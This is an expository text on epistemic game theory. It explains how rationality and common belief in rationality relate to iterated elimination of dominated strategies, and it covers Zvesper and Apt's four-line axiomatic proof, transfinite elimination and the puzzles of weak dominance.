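Tan and Werlang proved the theorem in this level-by-level form for any game with compact strategy sets and continuous payoffs, including the squared-distance game, whose elimination never ends. In a finite game elimination does end, so a finite number of orders is enough. Ann and Bob's three-by-three game needs only one order because its elimination takes two rounds, while the road vendors' game needs four.

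In general, rationality and m orders of belief in it guarantee no more than m + 1 rounds of elimination. In state 3 of Bonanno's model, both players are rational and both believe that both are rational, which is one order of belief. Bob plays g there, which survives two rounds and is eliminated in the third. Tan and Werlang state the general result that any strategy surviving m + 1 rounds is a best response to some hierarchy with m orders of belief in rationality.

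The induction is the theorist's reasoning about where the players' choices must lie, given their beliefs. The players do not have to eliminate any strategies themselves, and it does not matter how they came by their beliefs. The models do idealise the players in two ways. Payoffs are the same in every state, so the players have common knowledge of the game itself. Players also believe all the logical consequences of what they believe, because a possibility set that lies inside an event also lies inside every event containing it.

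One can also prove the theorem without counting rounds. Apt and Zvesper take an evident event in which everyone is rational and show that the choices made in it justify one another. This approach, which the next section explains, extends to infinite games.

### Every survivor is possible

Common belief in rationality does not rule out any survivors. If it did, the theorem would still be true, but weak. To prove this, we need a model for every finite game in which rationality is common knowledge and each survivor is played in some state. The simplest such model has one state for each combination of survivors. In each state, the players choose the strategies in that combination, and each player considers possible every state in which her own choice is the same. Every player is therefore certain that the others will play survivors, but she does not rule out any of their surviving strategies.

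Each player also needs probabilities that make her choice a best response. In *A Logical Characterization of Iterated Admissibility*, Halpern and Pass (2018) assign each surviving strategy a belief to which it is a best response and which gives positive probability only to the other players' surviving strategies. Such a belief exists by the hard half of the lemma. Because elimination has ended, no mixture of a player's surviving strategies dominates any one of them, so for each there is some belief about the others' surviving strategies that makes it at least as good as the rest.

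We still have to check that none of the player's eliminated strategies does better under that belief. The belief gives positive probability only to strategies that survive every round, so no round can eliminate a best response to it. Whichever of her original strategies is best under the belief is therefore a survivor, and the chosen strategy does at least as well.

Everyone is then rational in every state of the model, so in every state each player knows this, knows that the others know it, and so on. For Ann and Bob the model has four states: x with l, x with c, y with l, and y with c. Ann can think l and c equally likely whichever row she plays, and Bob can think x and y equally likely whichever column he plays. Each choice in the model then has an expected payoff of 2, the highest available. Even in the state with x and c, where each gets only 1, neither believes anything false.

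The possibility sets in this model always contain the actual state, so they represent knowledge. Bonanno concludes that common knowledge and common belief of rationality allow exactly the same outcomes. The two come apart under a stricter standard of choice. Suppose that a player also rejects an option if some alternative is at least as good in every state she considers possible and better in at least one. Bonanno's example has these payoffs, with Ann's first:

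| | c | d |
|---|---|---|
| **a** | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |
| **b** | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |

Suppose Ann plays b because she is certain that Bob will play c, and Bob plays d because he is certain that Ann will play b. Both meet the stricter standard, since each expects the same payoff from either option, and it can be common belief that they meet it. But Ann is wrong about Bob and gets 0. If she had knowledge in the formal sense, she would consider the actual state possible. She would then see that a is never worse than b and is better in that state, so she would reject b. Common knowledge of this stricter rationality therefore excludes an outcome that common belief allows.

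### What being a survivor amounts to

The converse shows that each survivor is compatible with common belief in rationality, but not that players who meet this assumption might play any of them, because their actual beliefs may be narrower. Suppose Ann has a single type, which is certain that Bob plays l, and Bob has a single type, which is certain that Ann plays x. Rationality is then common belief only when they play x and l, so the other three combinations of survivors cannot occur under the assumption.

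Friedenberg and Keisler (2020), in *Iterated Dominance Revisited*, interpret this in terms of who is making the prediction. A list of types is part of the description of the situation, and leaving a belief off the list means assuming it is common belief that nobody holds it. For players who share those beliefs, types not on the list are irrelevant. An outside analyst who knows the payoffs but not the beliefs has to allow for every possible list, and the outcomes she cannot exclude are exactly those that survive iterated elimination.

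This set can be large. If Ann and Bob each get 3 when she plays u and he plays l, 1 when she plays d and he plays r, and nothing otherwise, then each strategy is a best response to one of the other player's strategies, so none is strictly dominated. Common knowledge of rationality therefore excludes none of the four outcomes, including the two in which both get nothing.

Traditional game theory gives a sharper prediction by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a combination of strategies in which each player's strategy is a best response to the others' actual strategies. In the three-by-three game, x with l is an equilibrium and so is y with c, but x with c is not, because either player would do better by switching. Every strategy in a Nash equilibrium survives elimination, because it is a best response to strategies that also survive. A surviving strategy need not be part of an equilibrium, however.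 If only one combination survives in a finite game, it must be the only equilibrium, since John Nash proved that every finite game has at least one, possibly in mixed strategies.

In *Epistemic Conditions for Nash Equilibrium* (1995), Aumann and Adam Brandenburger asked what players would have to know for their choices to form an equilibrium. With two players and pure strategies, it is enough that each is rational and correctly certain of the other's choice. Each then plays a best response to what the other actually does, which is the definition of an equilibrium.

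A similar result covers mixed strategies, if we read a mixture as one player's uncertainty about the other's choice. Suppose Ann and Bob know each other's probabilities for these choices and know that both are rational. Bob then gives positive probability only to choices of Ann's that are best responses to her beliefs, and she does the same for him. The two sets of probabilities, read as mixed strategies, are therefore best responses to each other.

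With three or more players this argument fails, because two players may disagree about what the third will do. Tan and Werlang give a three-player example in which everyone's beliefs about the others' choices are common knowledge and the behaviour is still not a Nash equilibrium. Aumann and Brandenburger's result for such games requires that the players' expectations about one another's choices be common knowledge and that their beliefs come from a common prior, a single probability distribution that each player has updated on her private information.

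None of these results requires common knowledge of rationality, and the Stanford Encyclopedia gives an example in which one player is not even certain that the other is rational. Ann chooses u or d, and Bob chooses l or r. Each gets 2 from u with l, 1 from d with r, and nothing otherwise. Ann is certain that Bob will play r, and Bob is certain that Ann will play d. Both are right, so they reach an equilibrium. But Ann also thinks that, with probability one half, Bob expects u and d to be equally likely. If he did, l would give him 1 on average and r only one half, so playing r would be irrational. Ann therefore gives probability one half to Bob's being irrational.

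Common knowledge of rationality is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a Nash equilibrium. An equilibrium requires correct expectations, and critics have long asked how players who choose simultaneously could form them. The encyclopedia lists Tan and Werlang among the first to raise this objection. One answer is that people may learn what to expect from a shared history or culture, which is plausible for coordination games such as this one. The expectations then come from outside the game rather than from reasoning about its payoffs.

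### How the theorem developed

By the early 1980s, many game theorists were refining Nash equilibrium, because a game can have many equilibria and some of them look unreasonable. Others wanted to start from what a rational player would believe. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the earliest contribution to this approach was arguably a 1979 paper by Armbruster and Böge. Wolfgang Spohn's *How to Make Sense of Game Theory* (1982, reprinted in a 2001 collection) defends what he called a "puristic Bayesian" view. By the encyclopedia's account, his formulation is even closer to the modern theorem than those published in 1984.

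In 1984 Bernheim and Pearce independently proposed rationalizable strategies. In one of Pearce's definitions, a strategy is rationalizable if it belongs to a collection of strategies, some for each player, in which every strategy is a best response to a belief about the others' strategies in the collection. Each player can then defend her choice by a belief about the others, who can defend theirs in the same way, and so on. But neither paper had a formal notion of common belief, and Bonanno writes that they captured the idea only indirectly, through a procedure that removes strategies.

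Adam Brandenburger and Eddie Dekel gave formal statements in 1987. Friedenberg and Keisler credit them with showing that common belief in rationality allows only strategies that survive elimination, and that every game has some type model in which it allows all of them. In 1988 Tan and Werlang gave the proof by orders of belief. They also distinguished the surviving strategies from Bernheim and Pearce's rationalizable strategies, which also require common knowledge that the players act independently. Robert Stalnaker gave the version with states in 1994.

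The remaining question was whether there is a single type model in which common belief in rationality yields exactly the strategies that survive elimination. Tan and Werlang said that this holds in the model containing every hierarchy of beliefs whose levels agree with one another, and referred readers elsewhere for the proof. Later authors used a simpler requirement instead, called completeness, which means that for every belief a player could have about the others' choices and types, some type has that belief. Many came to think that completeness was enough for this result.

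A complete type model need not contain a state in which rationality is common belief. Friedenberg and Keisler constructed one without such a state for each game in a wide class of finite games, including all those without ties in which no player has a strategy that is always best. These models still allow any finite number of orders of belief in rationality, and m orders yield exactly the strategies that survive m + 1 rounds of elimination.

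A strategy that survives elimination may be compatible with every finite order of belief in rationality but not with all orders at once. For each m, some types have m orders of belief in rationality and make the strategy a best response. In a complete model, the set of these types gets strictly smaller as m grows, and infinitely many shrinking sets can have no member in common. For example, no number lies strictly between 0 and 1, between 0 and ½, between 0 and ⅓, and so on without end, because any positive number is too large for some of these intervals. If the set of types is compact and beliefs vary continuously with the type, some type belongs to every set, and common belief in rationality then yields exactly the survivors.

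Friedenberg and Keisler's result shows that compactness and continuity, which game theorists had tended to treat as technical conveniences, restrict what players can believe. A complete model has a type for every belief about types, yet it may have none for some infinite hierarchies of beliefs. The standard axioms of set theory are not even enough to prove that a complete model contains all second-order beliefs. This affects neither the elimination theorem nor its converse. The theorem is about whatever states with common belief in rationality a model has, even if there are none, and the converse needs only one suitable model for each game.

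If beliefs are sets of possibilities without probabilities, a model that leaves nothing out can be impossible. Brandenburger and Keisler showed this in 2006 with a paradox. A player's assumption is his strongest belief, the one that implies all his others. Suppose that Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong. If Ann does believe that Bob's assumption is wrong, she is certain that she believes it, which is what she thinks Bob assumes, so she must think he is right. If she does not believe it, she is certain that she does not, so she must think he is wrong. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no state can contain this combination of beliefs. They also proved that no model of this kind can have a type for every assumption about the other player's types that first-order logic can express.

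## The proof from axioms and what it assumes

The proof in the last section matches each order of belief with one round of elimination. Zvesper and Apt's proof does not count orders or rounds. They write "everyone is rational", "everyone believes" and "survives every round" as formulas, adopt two axioms and a rule of inference, and derive the theorem in four lines. Two further rules extend the result from best responses to strict dominance. The derivation covers games with any number of strategies and is short enough for a reader to check everything it uses.

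### Writing down a standard of choice

Zvesper and Apt use one formal language for standards of choice and another for beliefs. Formulas of the first language are about combinations of strategies, one for each player. The basic comparison, "o ≥ y given z", means that a particular player does at least as well with her strategy from o as with her strategy from y when the others play as in z. The letter o always stands for the combination being evaluated. The letter C stands for a context, a set of strategies for each player. The context may be what elimination has left so far, or what a player thinks might happen.

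With the signs ∀ ("for every") and ∃ ("there is"), one can write down three standards:

| Standard | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| **Best response, global** | ∃z in C, ∀y: o ≥ y given z | Against some single combination in C, the strategy does at least as well as every strategy in the original game. |
| **Undominated, global** | ∀y, ∃z in C: o ≥ y given z | No strategy in the original game does better against every combination in C. |
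| **Undominated, local** | ∀y in C, ∃z in C: o ≥ y given z | No strategy still in C does better against every combination in C. |

The two global standards differ only in the order of ∃ and ∀. Strategy D from the section on dominated strategies, which gives Ann a payoff of 1 in both columns, counts as undominated but not as a best response in this sense.

A standard is monotonic if a strategy that meets it in one context also meets it in every larger context. Both global standards are monotonic, because a combination that supports a strategy is still there when the context grows. The local standard is not monotonic, as Bob's column r shows in the three-by-three game with rows x, y, z and columns l, c, r. If r is the only column in the context, it passes because Bob has nothing to compare it with. If the context also includes l, r fails because l gives him a higher payoff in every row.

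A formula is positive if every mention of C is under an even number of negations, and every positive formula defines a monotonic standard. "There is a z in C" mentions C without negation, but "for every y in C" means "every y is either not in C or …", which negates it. Weak dominance does not give a positive formula even in its global version, so the proof does not extend to it.

### Collections that justify themselves

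In the same three-by-three game, the global best-response standard defines an operator, a rule that takes a collection of rows and columns and keeps only the strategies that meet the standard relative to that collection. Applied to the whole game, the operator drops r, which is not a best response to any row. The second application drops z, which is a best response only to r. The third changes nothing, so {x, y, l, c} is a fixpoint of the operator.

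The fixpoint that elimination reaches contains other fixpoints. The collection {x, l} is one because x and l are best responses to each other, and {y, c} is one for the same reason. The empty collection is also a fixpoint.

Alfred Tarski proved in 1955 that this happens with every monotonic operator. Applying the operator repeatedly, starting from the full set, leads to the largest fixpoint, which is the union of all self-justifying collections. A collection is self-justifying if every member passes relative to the collection itself.

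The half of Tarski's theorem needed here has a short proof. Suppose elimination removes some member of a self-justifying collection, and consider the first round that does so. The whole collection is still in the game when that round begins. The member passes the test relative to the collection, so by monotonicity it also passes relative to the larger set of strategies still in play. The round therefore does not remove it, which is a contradiction. So a self-justifying collection survives every round, and the proof does not require knowing the order in which strategies are eliminated.

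The elimination theorem therefore follows if the choices players make under rationality and common belief in rationality form a self-justifying collection.

### The four-line derivation

Formulas of the second language are true or false in the states of a belief model. Zvesper and Apt build them from four pieces:

- **rat**: every player's choice meets the chosen standard relative to the choices made in the states she considers possible.
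- **□χ**: every player believes χ, where χ can be any formula.
- **Oχ**: every player's choice meets the standard relative to the choices made in the states where χ is true.
- **νX.ψ**: the largest fixpoint of ψ, a formula that contains the variable X. When ψ is monotonic in X, this is the largest event that implies ψ when put in place of X.

The formulas rat and Oχ evaluate the same choices, but rat does so relative to what the player thinks possible, while Oχ uses a fixed event that does not depend on what she thinks.

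Common belief in rationality is written νX.□(X ∧ rat), where ∧ means "and". This is the largest event in which everyone believes that everyone is rational and that this same event has occurred. Zvesper and Apt abbreviate it to □\*rat. The formula νX.OX describes the largest event in which everyone's choice is good relative to the choices made in that event, so those choices all survive elimination.

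The system has two axioms and a rule, with → for "implies":

- **ratDis**: rat → (□χ → Oχ)
- **νDis**: νX.ψ → ψ, with νX.ψ put in place of X on the right
- **νInd**: from χ → ψ, with χ put in place of X, infer χ → νX.ψ

By ratDis, rational players who believe χ make choices that are good relative to χ. Suppose Ann is certain that Bob will play l, and she plays x, her best response to l. Let χ be an event that includes the states she considers possible and others in which Bob plays c or r. Her choice is still a best response to l, which Bob plays in some states of χ. If the standard for a good choice were not monotonic, adding states in this way could disqualify x, and the axiom would be false. The computer scientist Dexter Kozen published the other two principles in 1983. They correspond to the two halves of Tarski's theorem. The largest fixpoint justifies itself (νDis), and it contains everything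 that justifies itself (νInd).

Now let Y stand for rat ∧ □\*rat, the event that everyone is rational and that this is common belief. The derivation runs as follows:

1. rat → (□Y → OY), by ratDis with Y as χ
2. □\*rat → □Y, by νDis
3. Y → OY, from lines 1 and 2
4. Y → νX.OX, by νInd

By line 2, if rationality is common belief, then everyone believes Y, namely that everyone is rational and that this is common belief. Line 1 allows us to infer a fact about choices from that belief. Line 3 follows from lines 1 and 2, and states that whenever Y is true, each player's choice is good relative to the choices made in Y. Line 4 is the elimination theorem for the chosen standard.

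In the three-by-three game, line 3 already shows why Ann does not play z. If she played z in some state where Y is true, Bob would have to play r in such a state, because z is a best response only to r. Then r would have to be a best response to some row, and it is not.

### From best responses to strict dominance

With the global best-response standard, line 4 is about repeatedly removing strategies that are not best responses. The theorem game theorists usually quote is about strict dominance, which textbooks usually apply locally, comparing each strategy only with those still in the game. The four-line proof does not work as it stands for the local standard, because that standard is not monotonic.

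*Common Beliefs and Public Announcements in Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets* (Apt and Zvesper, 2018) shows that common knowledge of rationality need not exclude any strategy if "rational" means "undominated" in the local sense. Suppose Ann plays x, Bob plays r, and each considers only this state possible. Both get 0, and either could do better by switching. But the context contains only one strategy for each player, so it has no alternative that could dominate either choice, and both choices count as rational in the local sense. The same construction works for every cell of every payoff table.

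Zvesper and Apt therefore keep best response as the meaning of rationality and bring in local dominance only at the end. They need two rules for this:

- **Link**: if meeting standard φ implies meeting standard ψ, infer O_φ X → O_ψ X, where the subscript shows which standard O uses.
- **Incl**: from χ → ψ, infer νX.χ → νX.ψ, provided that χ is positive in X. There is no such condition on ψ.

A best response is globally undominated, because one combination z that works against every alternative y also works against each one separately. A globally undominated strategy is also locally undominated, because the local test has fewer alternatives. Link and Incl extend this implication to the fixpoints. Together with line 4, this shows that if the players are rational and commonly believe that they are, they choose only strategies that survive the iterated elimination of strictly dominated strategies.

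Incl can be trusted because a strict test removes at least as much as a lenient one at every stage, as long as the strict test is monotonic. Suppose that, after some round, every strategy that survives the strict procedure also survives the lenient one. A strategy that survives the next strict round passes the strict test relative to the strict survivors. By monotonicity, it also passes the strict test relative to the larger set of lenient survivors. It therefore passes the lenient test relative to that larger set and survives the next lenient round. The argument does not require the lenient test to be monotonic, so a standard that would be useless as a definition of rationality can still appear in the conclusion.

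### Elimination beyond infinity

In the squared-distance game, elimination ends after infinitely many rounds, since only 0 remains and 0 is the best response to itself. In other games, elimination must continue even after infinitely many rounds. Crescenzi gives an example in which Ann can choose 0, 2/3, 4/5, 6/7 and so on, or 1, and Bob can choose 1/2, 3/4, 5/6 and so on, or 1. Each receives the smaller of the two numbers, except that both receive nothing if both choose 1.

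At the start, the only dominated strategy is Ann's 0, because 2/3 always gives her a payoff of at least 1/2. After 0 is eliminated, the only dominated strategy is Bob's 1/2, then Ann's 2/3, then Bob's 3/4. Each number below 1 is eliminated in some finite round. The number 1 survives all of those rounds because no choice gives a higher payoff against any number below 1.

After all the finite rounds, each player has only 1 left, and playing 1 against 1 gives a payoff of zero. Every deleted number except 0 would give a higher payoff against 1. If the players compare 1 with their original strategies, they must reject it, so one more round after the infinitely many finite ones leaves them with no strategies. If they compare it only with the strategies that remain, there is no alternative, and the procedure stops there, with 1 for each player.

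Mathematicians number such rounds with ordinals, which continue beyond all the whole numbers. Round ω keeps the strategies that survived every finite round, and round ω + 1 applies the test again to those. In 1994 the economist Barton Lipman published a two-player game in which rationalizability, the procedure based on best responses, still removes a strategy after round ω. The process always ends, because each round before the last removes at least one strategy and there are more ordinals than strategies in any set. The four-line derivation is unchanged. The argument about the earliest round that removes a member of a self-justifying collection also works for ordinals, since any nonempty set of them has a smallest member.

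In Crescenzi's game, Ann can rationally choose 1 if she expects Bob to choose 3/4. If she expects a high enough number from him, choosing 1 is also compatible with any finite number of orders of belief in rationality. But if she holds all the orders, she must expect him to choose 1, the only number that survives every finite round of elimination. She has no best response to 1, because a higher number below 1 always pays more and 1 itself pays nothing. So the players in this game cannot be rational and also have common belief in rationality. The theorem holds vacuously here, because no state satisfies its assumptions.

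Global elimination correctly rules out every strategy in this game. The local procedure leaves both players with 1, so the usual wording of the theorem is true here but weaker than it could be. Apt (2007), in *Epistemic Analysis of Strategic Games with Arbitrary Strategy Sets*, proved that the global result is exact for every monotonic standard. Given enough rounds, the strategies that survive are the same as those players can choose under common knowledge of rationality, and the same as those they can choose under true common belief in it.

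Textbooks can usually rely on the local procedure. Crescenzi found that it always agrees with the global one if and only if, when it ends, every remaining dominated strategy is dominated by a strategy that is not itself dominated. All finite games meet this condition. The example does not, because 2/3 dominates the leftover 1, but 4/5 dominates 2/3, 6/7 dominates 4/5, and so on without end. The example also shows that getting the same result in every order does not guarantee a correct result, since local elimination can proceed in only one order here and still stops too early.

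### What a player has to be like

The derivation assumes little about belief. Zvesper and Apt point out that it needs no introspection, so players need not be certain of their own beliefs. It also does not need the principle, found in nearly every logic of belief, that believing "A and B" is the same as believing A and believing B. Their belief models place no conditions on the possibility sets.

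The derivation needs so few assumptions partly because of how it states common belief. The usual definition is an endless list of beliefs, but the derivation uses a single belief in an event that already combines everything on the list. Someone who held the beliefs separately would have to combine them before line 1 applied to her, and that requires the principle the derivation avoids. In belief models this step needs no extra assumption, because a player who believes each event on a list also believes that all of them have occurred.

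Line 1 then applies ratDis to the whole of Y, so a player must take every order of belief into account at once when she chooses. Zvesper and Apt show that one can define a rational player as someone whose choice is good relative to every event she believes. Suppose Ann, in the squared-distance game, accepts every statement of the form "Bob believes that I believe that he is rational", however long, but takes only the first three orders into account when she chooses, and picks 19. Her target is then higher than it would be if she had used everything she believes, and by this definition she is not rational, though most people would call her sensible enough.

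The four lines, like the counting proof, are the theorist's reasoning. Apt and Zvesper's 2018 paper describes the axioms as clarifying the "proof-theoretic principles assumed in players' reasoning", which seems too strong. The axiom ratDis connects what a player believes with what she does, but it leaves open how she gets from one to the other. Ann satisfies it even if she plays x out of habit, as long as x is a best response to something she considers possible. Players in a belief model always believe the theorem itself, but this is no evidence that they have followed the argument, because they believe everything that is true in all states, including theorems that nobody has proved yet.

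The same paper gives another account of elimination, in which the players carry out the steps themselves through public announcements, an idea from the logic of knowledge. Each player declares that she will not play any strategy that fails her standard, and those strategies are removed from the game. In the three-by-three game, Bob's first announcement rules out r, and Ann's second rules out z. Apt and Zvesper prove that repeating this leaves exactly the strategies that global elimination leaves, even if the standard is not monotonic. But the players cannot deviate from the protocol, so nobody can lie or keep quiet. In Crescenzi's game they would also have to make infinitely many announcements and then one more.

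### Uncertain beliefs and uncertain payoffs

The axiomatic proof uses a narrower best-response standard than most game theorists do. Under this standard, a player who chooses D because she thinks left and right are equally likely does not count as rational.

For finite games, Apt and Zvesper remove this restriction by accepting a strategy if some probability distribution over the context makes it best. This standard is also monotonic, because a distribution over a set can be extended to any set containing it by giving the added elements probability zero. The fixpoint argument therefore still works. By Pearce's equivalence between best responses and undominated strategies, the result is then iterated elimination of strategies dominated by mixed strategies.

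The derivation also covers players with probabilistic beliefs in infinite games. It works for any monotonic standard, so "globally undominated" can replace "best response". Anyone who maximises expected payoff meets this weaker standard, by the easy half of the lemma on dominated strategies. The global standard implies the local one, so Link and Incl apply as before. However, only pure strategies count as dominators in this version, so the conclusion may rule out fewer strategies.

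The assumption that players know one another's payoffs is not among the axioms, because the models build it in. De Bruin (2008), in *Common knowledge of payoff uncertainty in games*, makes this assumption explicit and relaxes it. In his two-player games, each player knows her own payoffs exactly and the other's only approximately. His formulas have a symbol for every strategy and every payoff, and he counts players as rational if they avoid weakly dominated strategies.

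De Bruin could not get from "Ann is rational" to "Bob knows what Ann will avoid" by the ordinary rules for knowledge, because his axiom for Ann's rationality has her exact payoffs among its conditions, and Bob does not know them. He therefore added axioms for that step. If Bob knows that Ann is rational and knows her own payoffs, and he knows roughly what those payoffs are, then he knows that she will avoid strictly dominated strategies. De Bruin's system thus includes a player's inference about another player, but as an assumption.

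### Other treatments in formal logic

De Bruin had already given a logical proof of the elimination theorem in his 2004 doctoral thesis. According to Zvesper and Apt, it is a proof schema, which produces a separate proof for each finite game and each number of rounds. The step from "every finite number of rounds" to "all rounds" is made outside the formal system. Zvesper and Apt's own proof uses νInd to make that step within the system, and its formulas name no particular strategies, so one derivation covers all games.

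For finite games whose payoffs only rank the outcomes, Bonanno instead starts from a standard logic of belief, including introspection. He adds axioms, for example that each player chooses exactly one strategy and is certain which one. His single axiom about rationality is that a player who chooses a strategy does not believe that some other strategy is better for her. If this axiom is true in every state of a model, then every strategy played in the model survives the iterated elimination of strategies dominated by pure strategies.

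The logic needs no formula for common belief, because if something is true in every state, then in every state everyone believes it, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. This makes for an elegant axiom, but Bonanno proves the result by reasoning about models. Zvesper and Apt derive theirs within the logic, so their list of the principles used is complete.

They also prove that their system is sound, meaning that every formula derivable in it is true in every state of every belief model. They do not prove completeness, the reverse claim that every formula true in all those states is derivable. The theorem does not need completeness, but without it, failing to derive a formula does not show that the formula is false in some state.

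The system also cannot derive the theorem's converse, that every survivor is compatible with common knowledge of rationality. Reversing the arrow in line 4 would give a false formula. For example, if Ann plays x while certain that Bob will play c, and Bob plays l, both have played survivors, but Ann's choice is a mistake. The true converse is that a suitable model exists for each game. The formulas describe what happens within a given model, so Apt and Zvesper prove the converse by constructing a model.

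### A proof of "if A, then B" is not evidence for A

Line 4 is true in every state of every belief model, including models where nobody is ever rational. In the game from the first section in which each player receives the number she names, there is no best response, so no player is rational in any state of any model. The theorem still holds for this game, as it does for the vendors' game.

A statement that is true in every model cannot show which model fits a real group of people. To predict what Ann and Bob will do, one has to show that they have the payoffs in the table, that each responds well to his or her beliefs, and that each is sure of this about the other, sure that the other is sure, and so on. The evidence for these claims has to come from outside the proof. A longer or more rigorous derivation would not make them more likely to be true. It would only make it more certain that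 the conclusion follows from them, which is not in real doubt.

The theorem can be used to reject its own assumptions, though. If Ann picks 30 in the squared-distance game, line 4 implies that either rationality and common belief in it did not both hold, or the payoffs were not what the analyst thought. It does not show which assumption failed, because Y combines all the orders of belief into a single event.

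The counting proof in the last section is more informative here. The number 30 survives two rounds of elimination but not the third. If the payoffs are right, then either Ann was not rational or she lacked first- or second-order belief in rationality. Doubts that begin only at the third order could not explain her choice.

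## Weakly dominated strategies and games played in turns

The elimination theorem covers strictly dominated strategies in games where everybody chooses at once. Game theorists have wanted to extend its reasoning to weakly dominated strategies and to games played in turns. Removing weakly dominated strategies gives sharp predictions for many auctions and votes, where strict dominance often removes little. And in many real conflicts, players move in turn and see what the others have done. Neither extension follows from the theorem.

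### A weakly dominated choice that both players can justify

Apt and Zvesper give a game that breaks the version for weak dominance:

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **U** | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |
| **D** | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 1, Bob 1 |

D gives Ann the same payoff as U against L and a higher payoff against R, so D weakly dominates U. Likewise, R weakly dominates L for Bob. Eliminating U and L leaves only D with R.

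Suppose that Ann plays U, Bob plays L, and both know this. Given the other's choice, Ann would gain nothing by switching to D, and Bob would gain nothing by switching to R. Neither has chosen a strategy that is weakly dominated given what that player knows, and this is common knowledge between them. So common knowledge of this kind of rationality does not restrict them to the strategies that survive elimination.

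The cause is that U is weakly dominated against the pair L and R but acceptable against L alone. When Ann learns that Bob will not play R, she loses her only reason to avoid U. As the first section showed, this never happens with strict dominance. In the last section's terms, the weak standard is not monotonic, and line 3 of the four-line derivation fails. In the model where the players always know the exact state, both meet the weak standard in two states, U with L and D with R. These states include all four strategies, but U is weakly dominated against L and R together, so the choices made in the event do not justify one another.

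Apt and Zvesper prove that the result in this example holds for any eliminated combination of strategies in which each strategy passes the test when its player knows exactly what the others do. Every pure-strategy Nash equilibrium has this property, because no player can gain by switching. Common knowledge that everyone meets the weak standard therefore cannot rule out any pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, even one that weak elimination removes.

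To reject U, Ann must give R positive probability. In a finite game, a strategy is not weakly dominated exactly when it is a best response to some cautious belief, meaning one that gives positive probability to every combination of the others' choices.

### The order of removal

Weak elimination also has trouble fixing its own result. The following game is based on an example in Samuelson (1991), in *Dominated Strategies and Common Knowledge*:

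| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | Ann 3, Bob 2 | Ann 2, Bob 2 |
| **M** | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |
| **B** | Ann 0, Bob 1 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |

T strictly dominates both M and B. If we remove only M, then L gives Bob 2 against T and 1 against B, while R gives him 2 and 0, so L weakly dominates R. Removing R and then B leaves T and L. If we remove B first instead, R weakly dominates L, and we end with T and R. If we remove M and B together, Bob gets 2 whatever he does, and both his columns stay. Ann gets 3 in one of these results and 2 in another, so the order matters to her.

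The usual remedy is to remove every weakly dominated strategy of every player in each round, which here leaves T with both columns. Bicchieri and Schulte (1996), in *Common Reasoning About Admissibility*, defend this rule as the one that matches how players who all avoid weakly dominated strategies would reason together. If Bob can see that Ann will never play M, he can see at the same time that she will never play B, so he has no reason to eliminate only one. The rule therefore gives a single surviving set, but whether players could coherently hold the beliefs it requires is a further question.

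### Samuelson's puzzle

They may not be able to. Here Ann has a safe row, which pays her 1 in any case, and a risky one:

| | l | r |
|---|---|---|
| **safe** | Ann 1, Bob 1 | Ann 1, Bob 0 |
| **risky** | Ann 1, Bob 0 | Ann 0, Bob 1 |

A cautious Ann plays the safe row because Bob might play r. Bob works this out and plays l. Ann can follow his reasoning, so she is now sure he will play l. But the safe and risky rows give her the same payoff against l, so the argument has removed her reason for playing safe.

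Samuelson used this circularity to prove that no model of this game makes it common knowledge that the players avoid weakly dominated strategies. By this he meant common knowledge that each player picks from a certain set, which contains exactly the strategies that are not weakly dominated given the other player's set. If Bob's set contains only l, then Ann's contains both rows. Neither of Bob's columns is weakly dominated against both rows, so his set must also contain r, which is a contradiction. If Bob's set does contain r, then Ann's contains only the safe row, so Bob's can contain only l, which is again a contradiction.

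The proof assumes that Bob rules out exactly the dominated rows, so he cannot be certain that Ann will choose the safe row when two rows give her the same payoff. If we let him be certain, the contradiction disappears, because Ann plays the safe row, Bob plays l, and both know it. Samuelson considered this and rejected it, arguing that if Bob excludes a row that is not dominated, something other than dominance must explain why. That is a fair reply if one wants to know what avoiding weak dominance implies by itself, although people who have met before often know each other's habits.

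His requirement does settle the game with U and D. R is never weakly dominated there, so Ann must always treat it as possible and must play D, and Bob's only best reply is R. The looser reading of the assumption therefore allows too many strategies in one game, while the stricter one allows none in another.

### Beliefs in layers

Brandenburger, Friedenberg and Keisler (2008), in *Admissibility in Games*, proposed a way for Ann to both include r and exclude it. They replace her single probability distribution with an ordered list of them. The first is her main hypothesis. She uses the second only to choose between options that tie under the first, the third only if they still tie, and so on. She treats a possibility that first appears later in the list as infinitely less likely than one that appears earlier, but she does not rule it out.

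In the safe-or-risky game, Ann can assign probability one to l in her first layer of beliefs and probability one to r in her second. Safe and risky give her the same expected payoff under the first layer. Under the second, safe yields 1 and risky yields 0, so she plays safe even though she is as sure of l as the argument requires.

The definition of belief has to change too, because Ann no longer believes outright that Bob is rational. Brandenburger and colleagues say that a player *assumes* an event if she considers everything in it infinitely more likely than anything outside it. In their account, a rational player rules nothing out and chooses the best option under her layered beliefs. They replace common belief in rationality with the condition that everyone is rational, assumes that the others are rational, assumes that the others assume this, and so on.

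This is coherent in every finite game, but it does not always lead to weak elimination. Consider a joint project in which both players always get the same payoff:

| | stop | go on |
|---|---|---|
| **quit** | 2 each | 2 each |
| **spoil** | 1 each | 0 each |
| **build** | 1 each | 3 each |

For Ann, quitting strictly dominates spoiling. Once "spoil" is eliminated, going on weakly dominates stopping for Bob. If "stop" is then eliminated too, Ann should build. Elimination predicts a payoff of 3 for each player.

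But suppose Bob's first layer is that Ann quits, his second that she spoils and his third that she builds. Both of his options give him 2 under the first layer. Under the second, he gets 1 by stopping and 0 by going on, so he stops. Ann, expecting this, quits. Bob still assumes that Ann is rational, since he ranks her one rational choice above the other two, and he can rank the two irrational ones in either order.

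The result changes if the model also contains a type of Ann who expects Bob to go on. Building is rational for her, but spoiling is not rational for any type. If Bob assumes that Ann is rational, he must then rank building above spoiling, so he goes on. Brandenburger and colleagues prove the general version for complete models, which here must contain every cautious layered belief and at least one type who is not cautious. They include the incautious type because a player who rules nothing out should allow for an opponent who rules something out. In such a model, the strategies consistent with rationality and m orders of assuming it are exactly those that survive m + 1 rounds of weak elimination.

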